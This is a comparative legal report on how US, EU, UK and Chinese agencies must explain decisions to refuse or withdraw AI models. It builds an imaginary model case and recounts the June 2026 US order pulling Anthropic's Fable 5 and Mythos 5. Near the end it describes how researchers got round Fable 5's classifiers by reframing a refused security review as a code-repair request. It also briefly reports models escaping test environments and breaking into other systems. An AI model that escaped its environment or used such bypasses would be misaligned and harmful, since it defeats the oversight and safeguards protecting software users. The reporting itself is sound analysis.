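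| Type of device | Enforcement would concentrate on flavoured cartridges | It refused flavoured liquids for refillable devices too | No change, and good reasons even if there had been one, since teenagers were following flavours from one device to another |
| Marketing plans | Plans to keep the product from children were "critical" | It did not evaluate the plans, "for the sake of efficiency" | The FDA did not contest the error, so the lower court had to decide again whether it mattered |

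The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had sided with the companies. In its 2024 opinion (reproduced by FindLaw), the majority complained of "regulatory switcheroos". The companies' best evidence was an internal memo of July 2021, in which the FDA called the lack of a randomised trial or cohort study a "fatal flaw". A memo of 17 August gave more room to other evidence, but the agency withdrew it eight days later, shortly before refusing the companies' products. The companies saw this as a secret standard. The Supreme Court accepted the FDA's assurance that it had used neither memo, because the companies had not made the strong showing of bad faith needed to look further.

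All nine justices joined the opinion, but it gives agencies an incentive to be vague. Justice Alito, who wrote it, described an agency that "was feeling its way toward a final stance" and would not tell applicants precisely what they had to provide. That vagueness helped the FDA, because it is harder to show that an agency changed its position when it had committed to little. Justice Sotomayor wrote separately to reject Alito's description. In her view, the FDA had reasonably left companies some flexibility, and they should have expected to need rigorous evidence. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the rule on changes of position covers informal guidance. A developer that relied on an official's speech or a web page would have an even weaker case.

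The FDA argued that its error over the marketing plans was harmless, because it had later read almost identical plans from other companies and refused them anyway. The Fifth Circuit had held that an error is harmless only if the law would have required the same decision regardless. The Supreme Court found this too strict, because returning a case is pointless when an agency made many sound findings and one bad one that plainly made no difference. But it also doubted the FDA's broader argument, since a court should generally send a decision back even when it thinks the agency would probably reach the same result for a different reason. The Court did not settle the exact rule. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit treated any error over another company's marketing plan as harmless in *Drip More, LLC v. FDA*.

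Nine days after that ruling, other e-cigarette companies won with an argument the Supreme Court had left open. In *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. FDA* (2026), the Fifth Circuit accepted that the FDA had not unlawfully changed its position, but held that its demand for a comparison with tobacco flavours was a general rule, so the APA required the agency to publish a proposal and consider comments before adopting it. The FDA had refused more than 1.2 million flavoured products and authorised 45 e-cigarette products of any kind. The judges found it implausible that over a million refusals could rest on essentially the same facts. They also cited internal memos from 2022 in which the agency's leaders had decided how to treat menthol products without hearing from the companies.

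Continuum of Risk's *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication*, a post by the law firm that represented the winners, says that the FDA may still consider comparisons and that the ruling did not authorize any product for sale. The Ninth Circuit disagrees that the comparison standard is a rule requiring notice and comment, according to Tobacco Law Blog's *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026), which also expected the FDA to appeal the Fifth Circuit's decision.

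If an agency refused licences to every model above an unpublished capability score, a developer could argue, as the e-cigarette companies did, that the score was a rule and that the agency should have consulted on it. The agency might answer that the APA exempts military and foreign affairs functions from this requirement. It could also cite the Supreme Court's second *Chenery* decision, which explained that an agency may need to work case by case when it meets a problem it could not foresee, has too little experience to fix a rule, or faces problems too varied for one. An agency that had judged five frontier models could plausibly rely on all three reasons, although the Fifth Circuit thought that the FDA could rely on none of them after a million refusals.

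The comparison with e-cigarettes is limited because the tobacco statute keeps a product off the market until the company proves its case, so weak evidence counts against the company. If Congress let developers release models freely unless an agency found a serious risk, weak evidence would count against the agency instead, and a court would find it harder to justify a ruling like the one in the FDA's favour.

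### How far judges defer

Companies that challenge technical refusals in court usually lose. The Regulatory Review's *Nothing to See Here, Move Along* (2025) cites the leading casebook on food and drug law, which reports that no company has ever persuaded a court to reverse the FDA's refusal of a new drug. The usual advice is to run more studies and apply again.

Judges are reluctant to second-guess scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment, though nobody could be sure of that over thousands of years. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the assumption. It said a court should generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise, at the frontiers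 of science. The Commission had also been open about the uncertainty and had explained that cautious assumptions elsewhere in its analysis helped to offset it.

The Court reasoned similarly in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), which concerned an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a basin in Utah. A lower court had faulted the federal railway regulator for saying too little about the extra drilling and refining that the line might cause. The Supreme Court reversed, saying that judges should accept an agency's choices about the depth and scope of an environmental study as long as they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

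A year earlier, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court had ended a different kind of deference, the forty-year-old *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In a dispute over whether herring boats had to pay for government observers, the Court ruled that the APA requires judges to decide questions of law for themselves. The APA also sets a more lenient test for an agency's factual findings and policy choices, which *Loper Bright* did not change. The law firm Carlton Fields, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, reads the e-cigarette ruling as a reminder of how much deference agencies still receive.

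Suppose a statute let an agency refuse any model that "adds a serious risk to critical infrastructure". A judge would decide independently whether hospitals are critical infrastructure, because that depends on what the statute means. Whether a model can break into hospital software is a question of fact, so the judge would ask only whether the record contained enough evidence for the agency's finding. The judge would defer most to the agency's prediction of how soon criminals would use the model. The word "serious" is harder to classify, because Congress sometimes uses an open-ended word to leave a judgement to the agency, and *Loper Bright* allows this.

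However, courts defer only to findings and predictions that an agency has made and explained, so an agency that never compared a model with its competitors cannot ask a court to trust its expertise on the comparison. A new AI office staffed largely by generalists might also have a weaker claim to special expertise than the nuclear regulator had.

### What a court does with bad reasons

A court that finds an explanation inadequate normally sets the decision aside, which lawyers call vacating it, and returns the matter to the agency. If the agency had withdrawn a model, the model can go back on the market, but if it had refused a licence, the developer is an applicant again and still can't release the model.

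Sometimes a court returns a decision to the agency but leaves it in force while the agency works on a better explanation. The leading case is *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., found that the Commission had not properly justified how it divided its costs among the companies it regulated. The court left the fees in place after weighing how serious the flaw was, including how likely it was that the agency had chosen wrongly, against the disruption that cancelling the fees would cause. The Commission would have had to refund them and might have been unable to recover the money, even if it later justified the same charges.

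This approach could hurt a developer whose model an agency had withdrawn. Government lawyers would argue that a dangerous model should not return to the market just because officials had explained themselves poorly, and a cautious judge might agree. The developer's best answer would be that the missing explanation leaves real doubt about whether the model is dangerous. Judges also disagree about how automatically courts should apply the usual remedy of setting a decision aside. In a footnote, the Fifth Circuit described it as an equitable remedy, which courts may withhold, but cited scholars who disagree.

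Litigation is also slow. The FDA refused the Triton and Vapetasia products in 2021. A panel of judges suspended the refusals while the case went on, and another panel ruled for the FDA in 2022. The full Fifth Circuit ruled for the companies in 2024, and the Supreme Court sent the case back in April 2025 with one issue still open. Because a case can take years, a developer would probably care most about an early order suspending the decision. Delay can also defeat the government. After it lost the census case, it had little time to give a better reason before printing the forms, and it dropped the citizenship question within weeks.

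### A refused licence, with short reasons and with full ones

Suppose that Heron, the imaginary model that can attack hospital software, needed a licence under the "serious risk to critical infrastructure" statute. In January, the agency had told developers that it would accept their own test results. On 1 March it sends Heron's developer this letter:

> "We refuse a licence for Heron because the model raises national security concerns."

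Alternatively, it might have sent this one:

> "We refuse a licence for Heron because it adds a serious risk to critical infrastructure. In February we gave Heron 40 unpatched flaws in hospital software. With its safeguards on, it wrote working attacks on 14. We gave the same task to the three most capable models then available, and none wrote any. Hospitals need about three months to patch these flaws. We considered a licence for verified security firms only, but you told us you cannot yet verify users. In January we said we would accept developers' own tests. We now run our own as well, because developers' tests have missed attacks of this kind. We recognise this has delayed your launch, but the risk to patients outweighs the delay. We will reconsider once hospitals have patched the flaws or you can block the attacks."

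| What the court examines | The one-sentence letter | The longer letter |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons given at the time | "National security concerns" could mean almost anything, and the agency's lawyers cannot add the hospital tests later | The agency relied on specific attacks on hospitals and can defend the refusal on that ground |
| Link between facts and decision | The agency cites no facts, does not mention infrastructure and considers no alternative | The tests, the comparison and the patching time support the finding, and the agency explains why limited access would not work |
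| Change of position | The agency ignores its January guidance | The agency admits the change, gives a reason and weighs the cost to the developer |
| Real reason | The developer has almost nothing specific to disprove | The developer can check whether the agency licensed another model that wrote similar attacks |
| Deference | The agency has explained no finding or prediction to which a judge could defer | The judge defers on the tests and the patching time, but decides alone whether hospitals are critical infrastructure |
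| Likely result | The court returns the application to the agency, and Heron still has no licence | The court upholds the refusal, even if the judge would have granted the licence |

The short letter might still be enough, because *State Farm* allows a court to uphold a poorly worded decision if the court can reasonably work out how the agency reached it. If the official who refused the licence had adopted a staff memo about the hospital tests, a judge might read the two documents together, but a memo that staff wrote after the developer sued would not help. The FDA attached a long technical review to each of its refusals, which made it easy to read them together.

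The longer letter could also be wrong, for instance if the testers gave Heron unrealistic help. If the developer raised that objection before 1 March and the agency ignored it, a court might well find that the agency had overlooked an important aspect of the problem. If the developer first raised it in court, the judge would probably consider only the record and defer to the testers. The developer therefore needs to know about the tests while its application is still open, but section 555(e) entitles it to an explanation only after the agency has refused.

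## What European Union, British and Chinese law require

European Union law normally requires an authority to let a company respond before deciding against it, and to give reasons with the decision. British judges require reasons where a statute or fairness calls for them. Chinese law requires officials to explain why they refuse a licence, but it is doubtful whether the registration of an AI service counts as a licence.

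### The general duty in European Union law

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU's institutions to state reasons for every legal act. This duty covers general regulations and decisions both for and against a company, so it is much wider than anything in the APA. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the duty part of a personal right to good administration. The article also entitles people to see their file and to be heard before an institution takes a measure against them.

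*Commission v Sytraval* (1998), a case about state aid, shows how fully an EU institution must explain a decision. French security companies had complained that a subsidiary of the post office was receiving unlawful subsidies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, found no aid, and the companies sued. The Court of Justice held that a statement of reasons must let the people concerned understand the decision and let judges review it, although it need not discuss every fact and legal point. The Commission's decision failed this test. Because that decision favoured the subsidiary, the case is a useful precedent for decisions to clear AI models. A developer's competitor could also argue that a clearance lacked adequate reasons, if the court accepted that the clearance affected the competitor closely enough for it to sue.

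An authority must normally give its reasons when it issues its decision. In *Elf Aquitaine v Commission* (2011), the Commission had fined the oil company Elf for a cartel that its chemicals subsidiary had joined. Elf had argued in detail that it did not control the subsidiary's conduct, and the Commission had replied with little more than assertions. The Court annulled Elf's fine and said that an institution cannot make up for a missing explanation by supplying it during the lawsuit. American judges reach a similar result under *Chenery*.

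Judges have found it harder to settle how closely to examine technical decisions. For years the Court of Justice intervened only if the Commission had made an obvious mistake or misused its power. It began to require more of the Commission in *Technische Universität München* (1991). A Munich university had imported a Japanese electron microscope, which was free of customs duty only if no manufacturer in the European Community made an equivalent. The Commission decided that one did, on the advice of a group of experts whose opinion it always followed.

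The Court held that procedural protections matter even more when an institution has wide discretion over a complex technical question. The institution must examine the whole case carefully and impartially, let the person concerned give their views, and give adequate reasons for its decision. The Commission had met none of these requirements. The university had no chance to explain its needs to the experts, and there was no evidence that the experts knew enough about the sciences involved.

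Later judgments built on this. *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002) concerned an EU ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, imposed against the advice of the EU's own scientific committee. The court upheld the ban, but said that an institution that departs from expert advice must give reasons at a comparable scientific level. *Tetra Laval* (2005) concerned a merger that the Commission had blocked because it predicted that a maker of drinks cartons would use its strength in cartons to dominate the market for plastic-bottle machinery. The Court of Justice ruled against the Commission and held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support such a prediction.

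If the Commission stopped Heron, a European court would probably ask whether the people who ran the tests on hospital software were competent, whether they had considered the developer's objections and whether their results supported the forecast of harm. It would not repeat the tests. *Tetra Laval* gives a developer more grounds to challenge the decision than *Baltimore Gas* does in the United States.

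### How the Commission can restrict a model under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most advanced ones, which it treats as carrying "systemic risk". A developer does not need approval before releasing such a model, so the Commission must initiate action, through its AI Office, if it wants to block one.

The process would usually start with an evaluation. The European Commission's *Article 92* page, which reproduces the current text, gives two grounds for one. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its developer is obeying the Act, if the Office lacks enough information to tell, or to investigate a systemic risk. An investigation of systemic risk may follow an alert from the 60 independent experts described in the European Commission's *AI Act Scientific Panel*. When the Commission requests access to a model,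 it must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, even before it has found anything.

The Commission added detailed rules in July 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand access to the model's source code and its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. This protects the tests, but it prevents the developer from reconstructing them from its own records. If the testers gave Heron unrealistic help, its developer would find out only if the Commission described the test.

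Next, the Commission may ask the developer to act. The European Commission's *Article 93* text lists three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with the Act's basic duties for general-purpose models
- measures to reduce a risk, where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it

Oddly, the demanding requirement of serious concern applies only to the second kind. Under the text, a withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would still apply the general EU principle of proportionality, so the Commission would have to explain why a milder measure, such as limiting Heron to verified security firms, would not be enough.

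The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests a measure. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

### What the developer is entitled to

The AI Act borrows its main procedural protections from product-safety law. Article 94, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 94*, applies Article 18 of an older regulation to providers of general-purpose models "mutatis mutandis", meaning with the changes needed for the different setting. National inspectors use that regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), to take unsafe goods off the market.

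Under Article 18, an authority must state the "exact grounds" for any measure, decision or order. It must send the decision to the company without delay and explain how and by when the company can challenge it. Before deciding, it must give the company at least 10 working days to respond. An authority can skip this hearing if the matter is too urgent, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review what it did.

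The requirement to give "exact grounds" is stricter than the APA's requirement of a brief statement. A letter saying that Heron "raises national security concerns" would almost certainly not meet it, because the developer could not tell which risk the Commission meant or which rule covered it. A developer that ignores a request under Article 93 can be liable for a heavy fine, so the Commission would have a weak argument if it claimed that the article lets it make only a "request", which is not a measure, decision or order. No court has yet ruled on this question.

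Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a requested measure faces a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing the fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, a much wider power than courts have in ordinary judicial review.

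The July 2026 regulation gives the developer at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The developer may see the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential passages removed. The Commission normally shows the unredacted file only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not pass the contents on to the developer. Their access could help if the case against Heron relied on a competitor's test results.

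The regulation gives access to the file only after the preliminary findings, which the Commission sends when it is considering a fine. A developer that withdrew its model as soon as the Commission asked would never reach that stage. It would be told the exact grounds and would usually get a hearing, but to see the file it would have to rely on the general right in the Charter.

The same regulation lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. It may do so if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie (first-sight) finding that the developer has broken the Act. A developer could question whether this power is lawful. The two provisions of the AI Act that the regulation cites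 as its basis let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, but neither mentions a power to block a model. The Commission might reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict models and that the regulation only sets out how it does so in an emergency. However, Article 93 refers to requests, while the regulation refers to orders.

EU law also requires reasons for some clearances. If the Commission opens proceedings and finds no grounds for a fine, it must close them by a decision, and Article 296 requires it to give reasons for that decision. It must also give reasons for a decision that makes a developer's commitments binding. Companies that build products on someone else's model can lodge complaints about it, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. If a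 complaint led to the proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing them. But if the AI Office looks at a model and never opens proceedings, it makes no formal decision and so doesn't have to give reasons.

### Whether the Commission has used its powers

All these powers are in force. The AI Act's enforcement rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2026, and the July regulation took effect eight days later. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, has been in force since 27 July, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. The omnibus mainly postponed duties for other kinds of AI system. The Commission's online text marks the passages the omnibus changed, and none are in Articles 92, 93 or 101. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the omnibus was still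 being negotiated, also concluded that its delays did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

The Commission has so far used only the mildest of these powers, which is to demand information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions in November about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

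On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not publicly asked any developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The proceedings Bloomberg described could end in fines without taking any model off the market.

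They would also test the limits of the Act, which exempts research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers argue this exemption puts a model's behaviour during testing outside the Commission's authority. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk. If it fined either company, it would have to answer the lawyers' objection in its statement of reasons, and *Elf Aquitaine* suggests that a court would not accept a bare assertion.

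Formal decisions may remain rare. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool and reserves its formal powers for when these are not enough. A developer might delay or change a model after such a dialogue, and outsiders would have no decision to read. The AI Office may also be understaffed. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030. Without enough testers, the office would struggle to state exact grounds within days.

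### When British law requires reasons

British common law, the part of the law that judges have developed, has no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes impose one, and judges add it where fairness requires. The leading case is *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody* (1993), brought by prisoners serving mandatory life sentences for murder. Judges advised the Home Secretary on the minimum time each prisoner should serve, but he made the decision and did not have to follow their advice. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the prisoners had to know the gist of that advice and, if he had departed from it, why. His decision mattered greatly to them, and without reasons they could not tell whether he had made a mistake that a court could correct.

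Fairness doesn't always require an explanation. In another case from 1993, a funding council had given the Institute of Dental Surgery a lower research rating than the institute expected, which cost it money. The court held that the council did not have to explain the rating, because it was a pure exercise of academic judgement. A government that blocked an AI model might make the same argument about its experts' view of the danger. But the ruling would not apply well to Heron, because officials would have to apply a legal test to specific findings about hospital software, and a developer could check many of those findings.

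*Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017) extended the duty to give reasons to decisions in an applicant's favour. A council had approved more than 600 homes in and around a protected landscape near Dover, although its own planning officers had recommended a smaller scheme. Environmental assessment regulations required the council to give reasons. The Supreme Court cancelled the permission and held that the common law would also have required reasons, because the council had rejected its officers' advice on a controversial project that departed from important planning policies. By analogy, a minister who cleared a model against the advice of government testers might have to explain the decision to others besides the model's developer.

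*South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004) sets the usual test for adequate reasons. Mrs Porter, a Gypsy in poor health, lived in a mobile home on land where planning policy allowed almost no development. An inspector let her stay, and the council argued that his reasons were inadequate. The House of Lords upheld his decision. It said that reasons can be short, but must be intelligible and show how the decision-maker resolved the main disputed issues. They should help a disappointed developer judge whether a different proposal might succeed, and help opponents see what the decision means for future cases. A court will intervene only if poor reasons have substantially harmed the person who complains.

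The longer of the two Heron letters would pass this test easily. Unlike the one-sentence letter, it addresses the main dispute, which is whether other models can do the same thing, and tells the developer what would change the result.

These rules currently have little to apply to, because no British body appears to have a general power to block a frontier model. The government's AI Security Institute tests such models, sometimes before release, but developers give it access voluntarily and it cannot stop a launch. Other bodies have narrower powers. The data protection regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data unlawfully, and must give reasons in its notice. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to order internet providers to block an online service that seriously breaks the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers some chatbots. Ministers can refuse a licence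 to export sensitive technology, and must tell the applicant why in writing. None of these powers would let officials keep Heron from British users simply because it can attack hospitals.

### Registration in China

China checks AI services before the public can use them. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials apply this condition broadly, so it covers most public chatbots. The company applies to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and the central office then reviews the case. The measures do not cover a model that a company only develops or uses internally.

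A Chinese standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks that companies should test for, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy. A company has to prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on. The company also needs at least 500 questions on similar subjects that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. In this respect, a Chinese developer knows more about its test than an American developer, who cannot look up the classified threshold in Executive Order 14409. However, the standard mostly covers the content of a model's answers, so a model that can attack hospital software could still pass.

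Article 38 of China's Administrative Licensing Law requires an agency that refuses a licence to explain why in writing and to tell the applicant how to seek a review or go to court. Article 40 requires the agency to publish the licences it grants, but not its reasons for granting them.

It is uncertain whether the Licensing Law covers AI services. Officially, the process is a *bei'an*, or filing, which in theory only puts information on record. The Licensing Law bars ministries from creating new licences through their own rules, and the Interim Measures are such rules, so the CAC has good reason to avoid calling the process a licence. In practice a company waits for approval before launching, and a developer could argue that this makes the filing effectively a licence. The CAC's separate rules on algorithms impose a weaker duty. If a company's papers are incomplete, officials must refuse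 the filing and explain why within 30 working days. That duty does not cover a company whose papers are complete but whose model performs badly.

The CAC publishes lists of the services it has registered, and had registered 302 by the end of 2024. It does not publish refusals or explain its approvals. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear. The company asked its peers what to change and passed on the second attempt. The whole process took months. A single anonymous account can't show how common this is, but it suggests that some developers have to guess why they failed even when they know the published test.

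| Law | Who must explain | To whom | When | Are clearances covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and treaties | The Commission | The developer | With the decision, normally after a hearing | Yes, if the Commission formally closes proceedings or accepts binding commitments |
| British common law | A public body, where fairness requires it | The person affected, and sometimes the public | Normally with the decision | Sometimes, as in *Dover* |
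| Chinese licensing law, if it applies | The licensing agency | The applicant | With the written refusal | No, the agency only publishes the licence |
| Chinese algorithm filing rules | The CAC | The company that filed | Within 30 working days, if papers are incomplete | No, the CAC only publishes the registration |

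## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026, the United States Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The department lifted the order 18 days later. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called it the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The European Commission has not publicly asked any developer to withdraw a model. US officials gave several reasons for the order, but most reached the public through unnamed sources or social media.

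### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. Fable 5 was for the general public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic set these to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be unlikely to obtain anything dangerous.

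The government knew the release was coming. A source close to Anthropic said the company had notified officials several times and they had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A person close to the company told Freifeld, a Reuters reporter, that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. If officials did approve the model, they changed their minds within three days, but they may instead have stayed silent and never reached a view.

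On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. It had shared the findings with Anthropic first, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

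The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a Politico story, officials said they had urged Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow. He asked for more time and information but did not agree to withdraw the model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A senior White House official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

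A person close to Anthropic denied that anyone had begged, or even asked. By the company's account, officials called at about 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and referred to foreign nationals, but he wanted the models offline for everyone. When Amodei realised that the models would have to go offline, he called Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

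### What Lutnick wrote

The order was an is-informed letter, a private letter telling one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item or transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the Commerce Department often sends such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

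Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He explained how to apply and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed. He cited two legal provisions:

- **50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)** allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, or ECRA, the main United States statute on exports of civilian technology with military uses.
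- **15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b)** allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries.

Lutnick took the risk he named from the regulation. He warned of "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to, a 'military-intelligence end use'", according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, but did not say what had created that risk or mention cybersecurity or Amazon's warning.

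Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two further gaps. Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. He also did not explain why the order covered Canadians, Britons and Anthropic's own foreign employees, when the regulation applies to a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. One possible justification is that Chinese intelligence officers could open accounts in a friendly country.

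He also gave no separate reason for including Mythos 5. Amazon's researchers had got round safeguards on Fable, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to vetted organisations.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) is more sympathetic on one point. It says that the models' reported ability to attack software gives the finding of risk a factual basis in the public record. However, the firm's lawyers found no precedent for using that finding to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. They also note that the department had long treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, a point a customer raised in a lawsuit on 23 June.

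### The reasons officials gave elsewhere

Reporters soon published other explanations. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave the first on the day of the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) and *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) each added another over the weekend.

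| Date | Who gave the reason | To whom | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Officials, by phone | Anthropic | A "national security threat", without details, by Anthropic's account |
| 12 June | Lutnick, by letter | Anthropic | The risk of military-intelligence use |
| 12 June | An unnamed official | Axios | Another company's jailbreak, and the need to keep the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own security |
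| 13 June | David Sacks, a presidential adviser | The public, on X | A serious jailbreak that Anthropic had refused to fix |
| 13 June | An unnamed person familiar with the matter | Albergotti, of Semafor | Suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos |
| 14 June | A senior official | Lawrence, of Fox Business | Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem |

Sacks made the fullest public case for the order. He co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers and used to run the administration's AI policy, but he did not make the decision to issue it. He said his account was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government.

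Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports Sacks's argument that only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's full cyber capabilities, and that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way to bypass them. Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, so Sacks did not see how it could call the bypass minor. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had issued the order "reluctantly" when he refused.

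This argument is reasonable if the jailbreak gave access to Mythos's capabilities. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April because it thought the model too risky for wide distribution. But the argument is much weaker if the jailbreak gave users only what they could already get from other models.

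Sacks also denied that the order was connected to the administration's earlier disputes with Anthropic. In March, the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made Sacks's denial harder to believe by celebrating the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

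Each reason would have required a different response from Anthropic. It could fix a jailbreak with a better classifier and respond to suspected Chinese access by vetting Mythos's users more carefully. If the problem was the government's own weak security, Anthropic could only wait. Worries about Chinese access might also explain why the order covered Mythos 5, but an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access when it discussed the Fable jailbreak.

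### What Amazon's researchers found

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic gave her a copy. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this normal defensive work and says developers could not prevent it without making their models worse at repairing software.

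The same work can also help an attacker, since a repair shows where the flaw was, and many organisations are slow to install repairs. People who spoke to Axios for *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) said Amazon's main concern was that Fable would write "proofs of concept", code that shows how to exploit a flaw. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said only that Fable had found a few minor, known flaws. On 30 June, Anthropic added that Fable had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

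Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak added no risk beyond what other models already posed. Its tests found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the older GPT-5.4 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government had the report and could repeat the tests.

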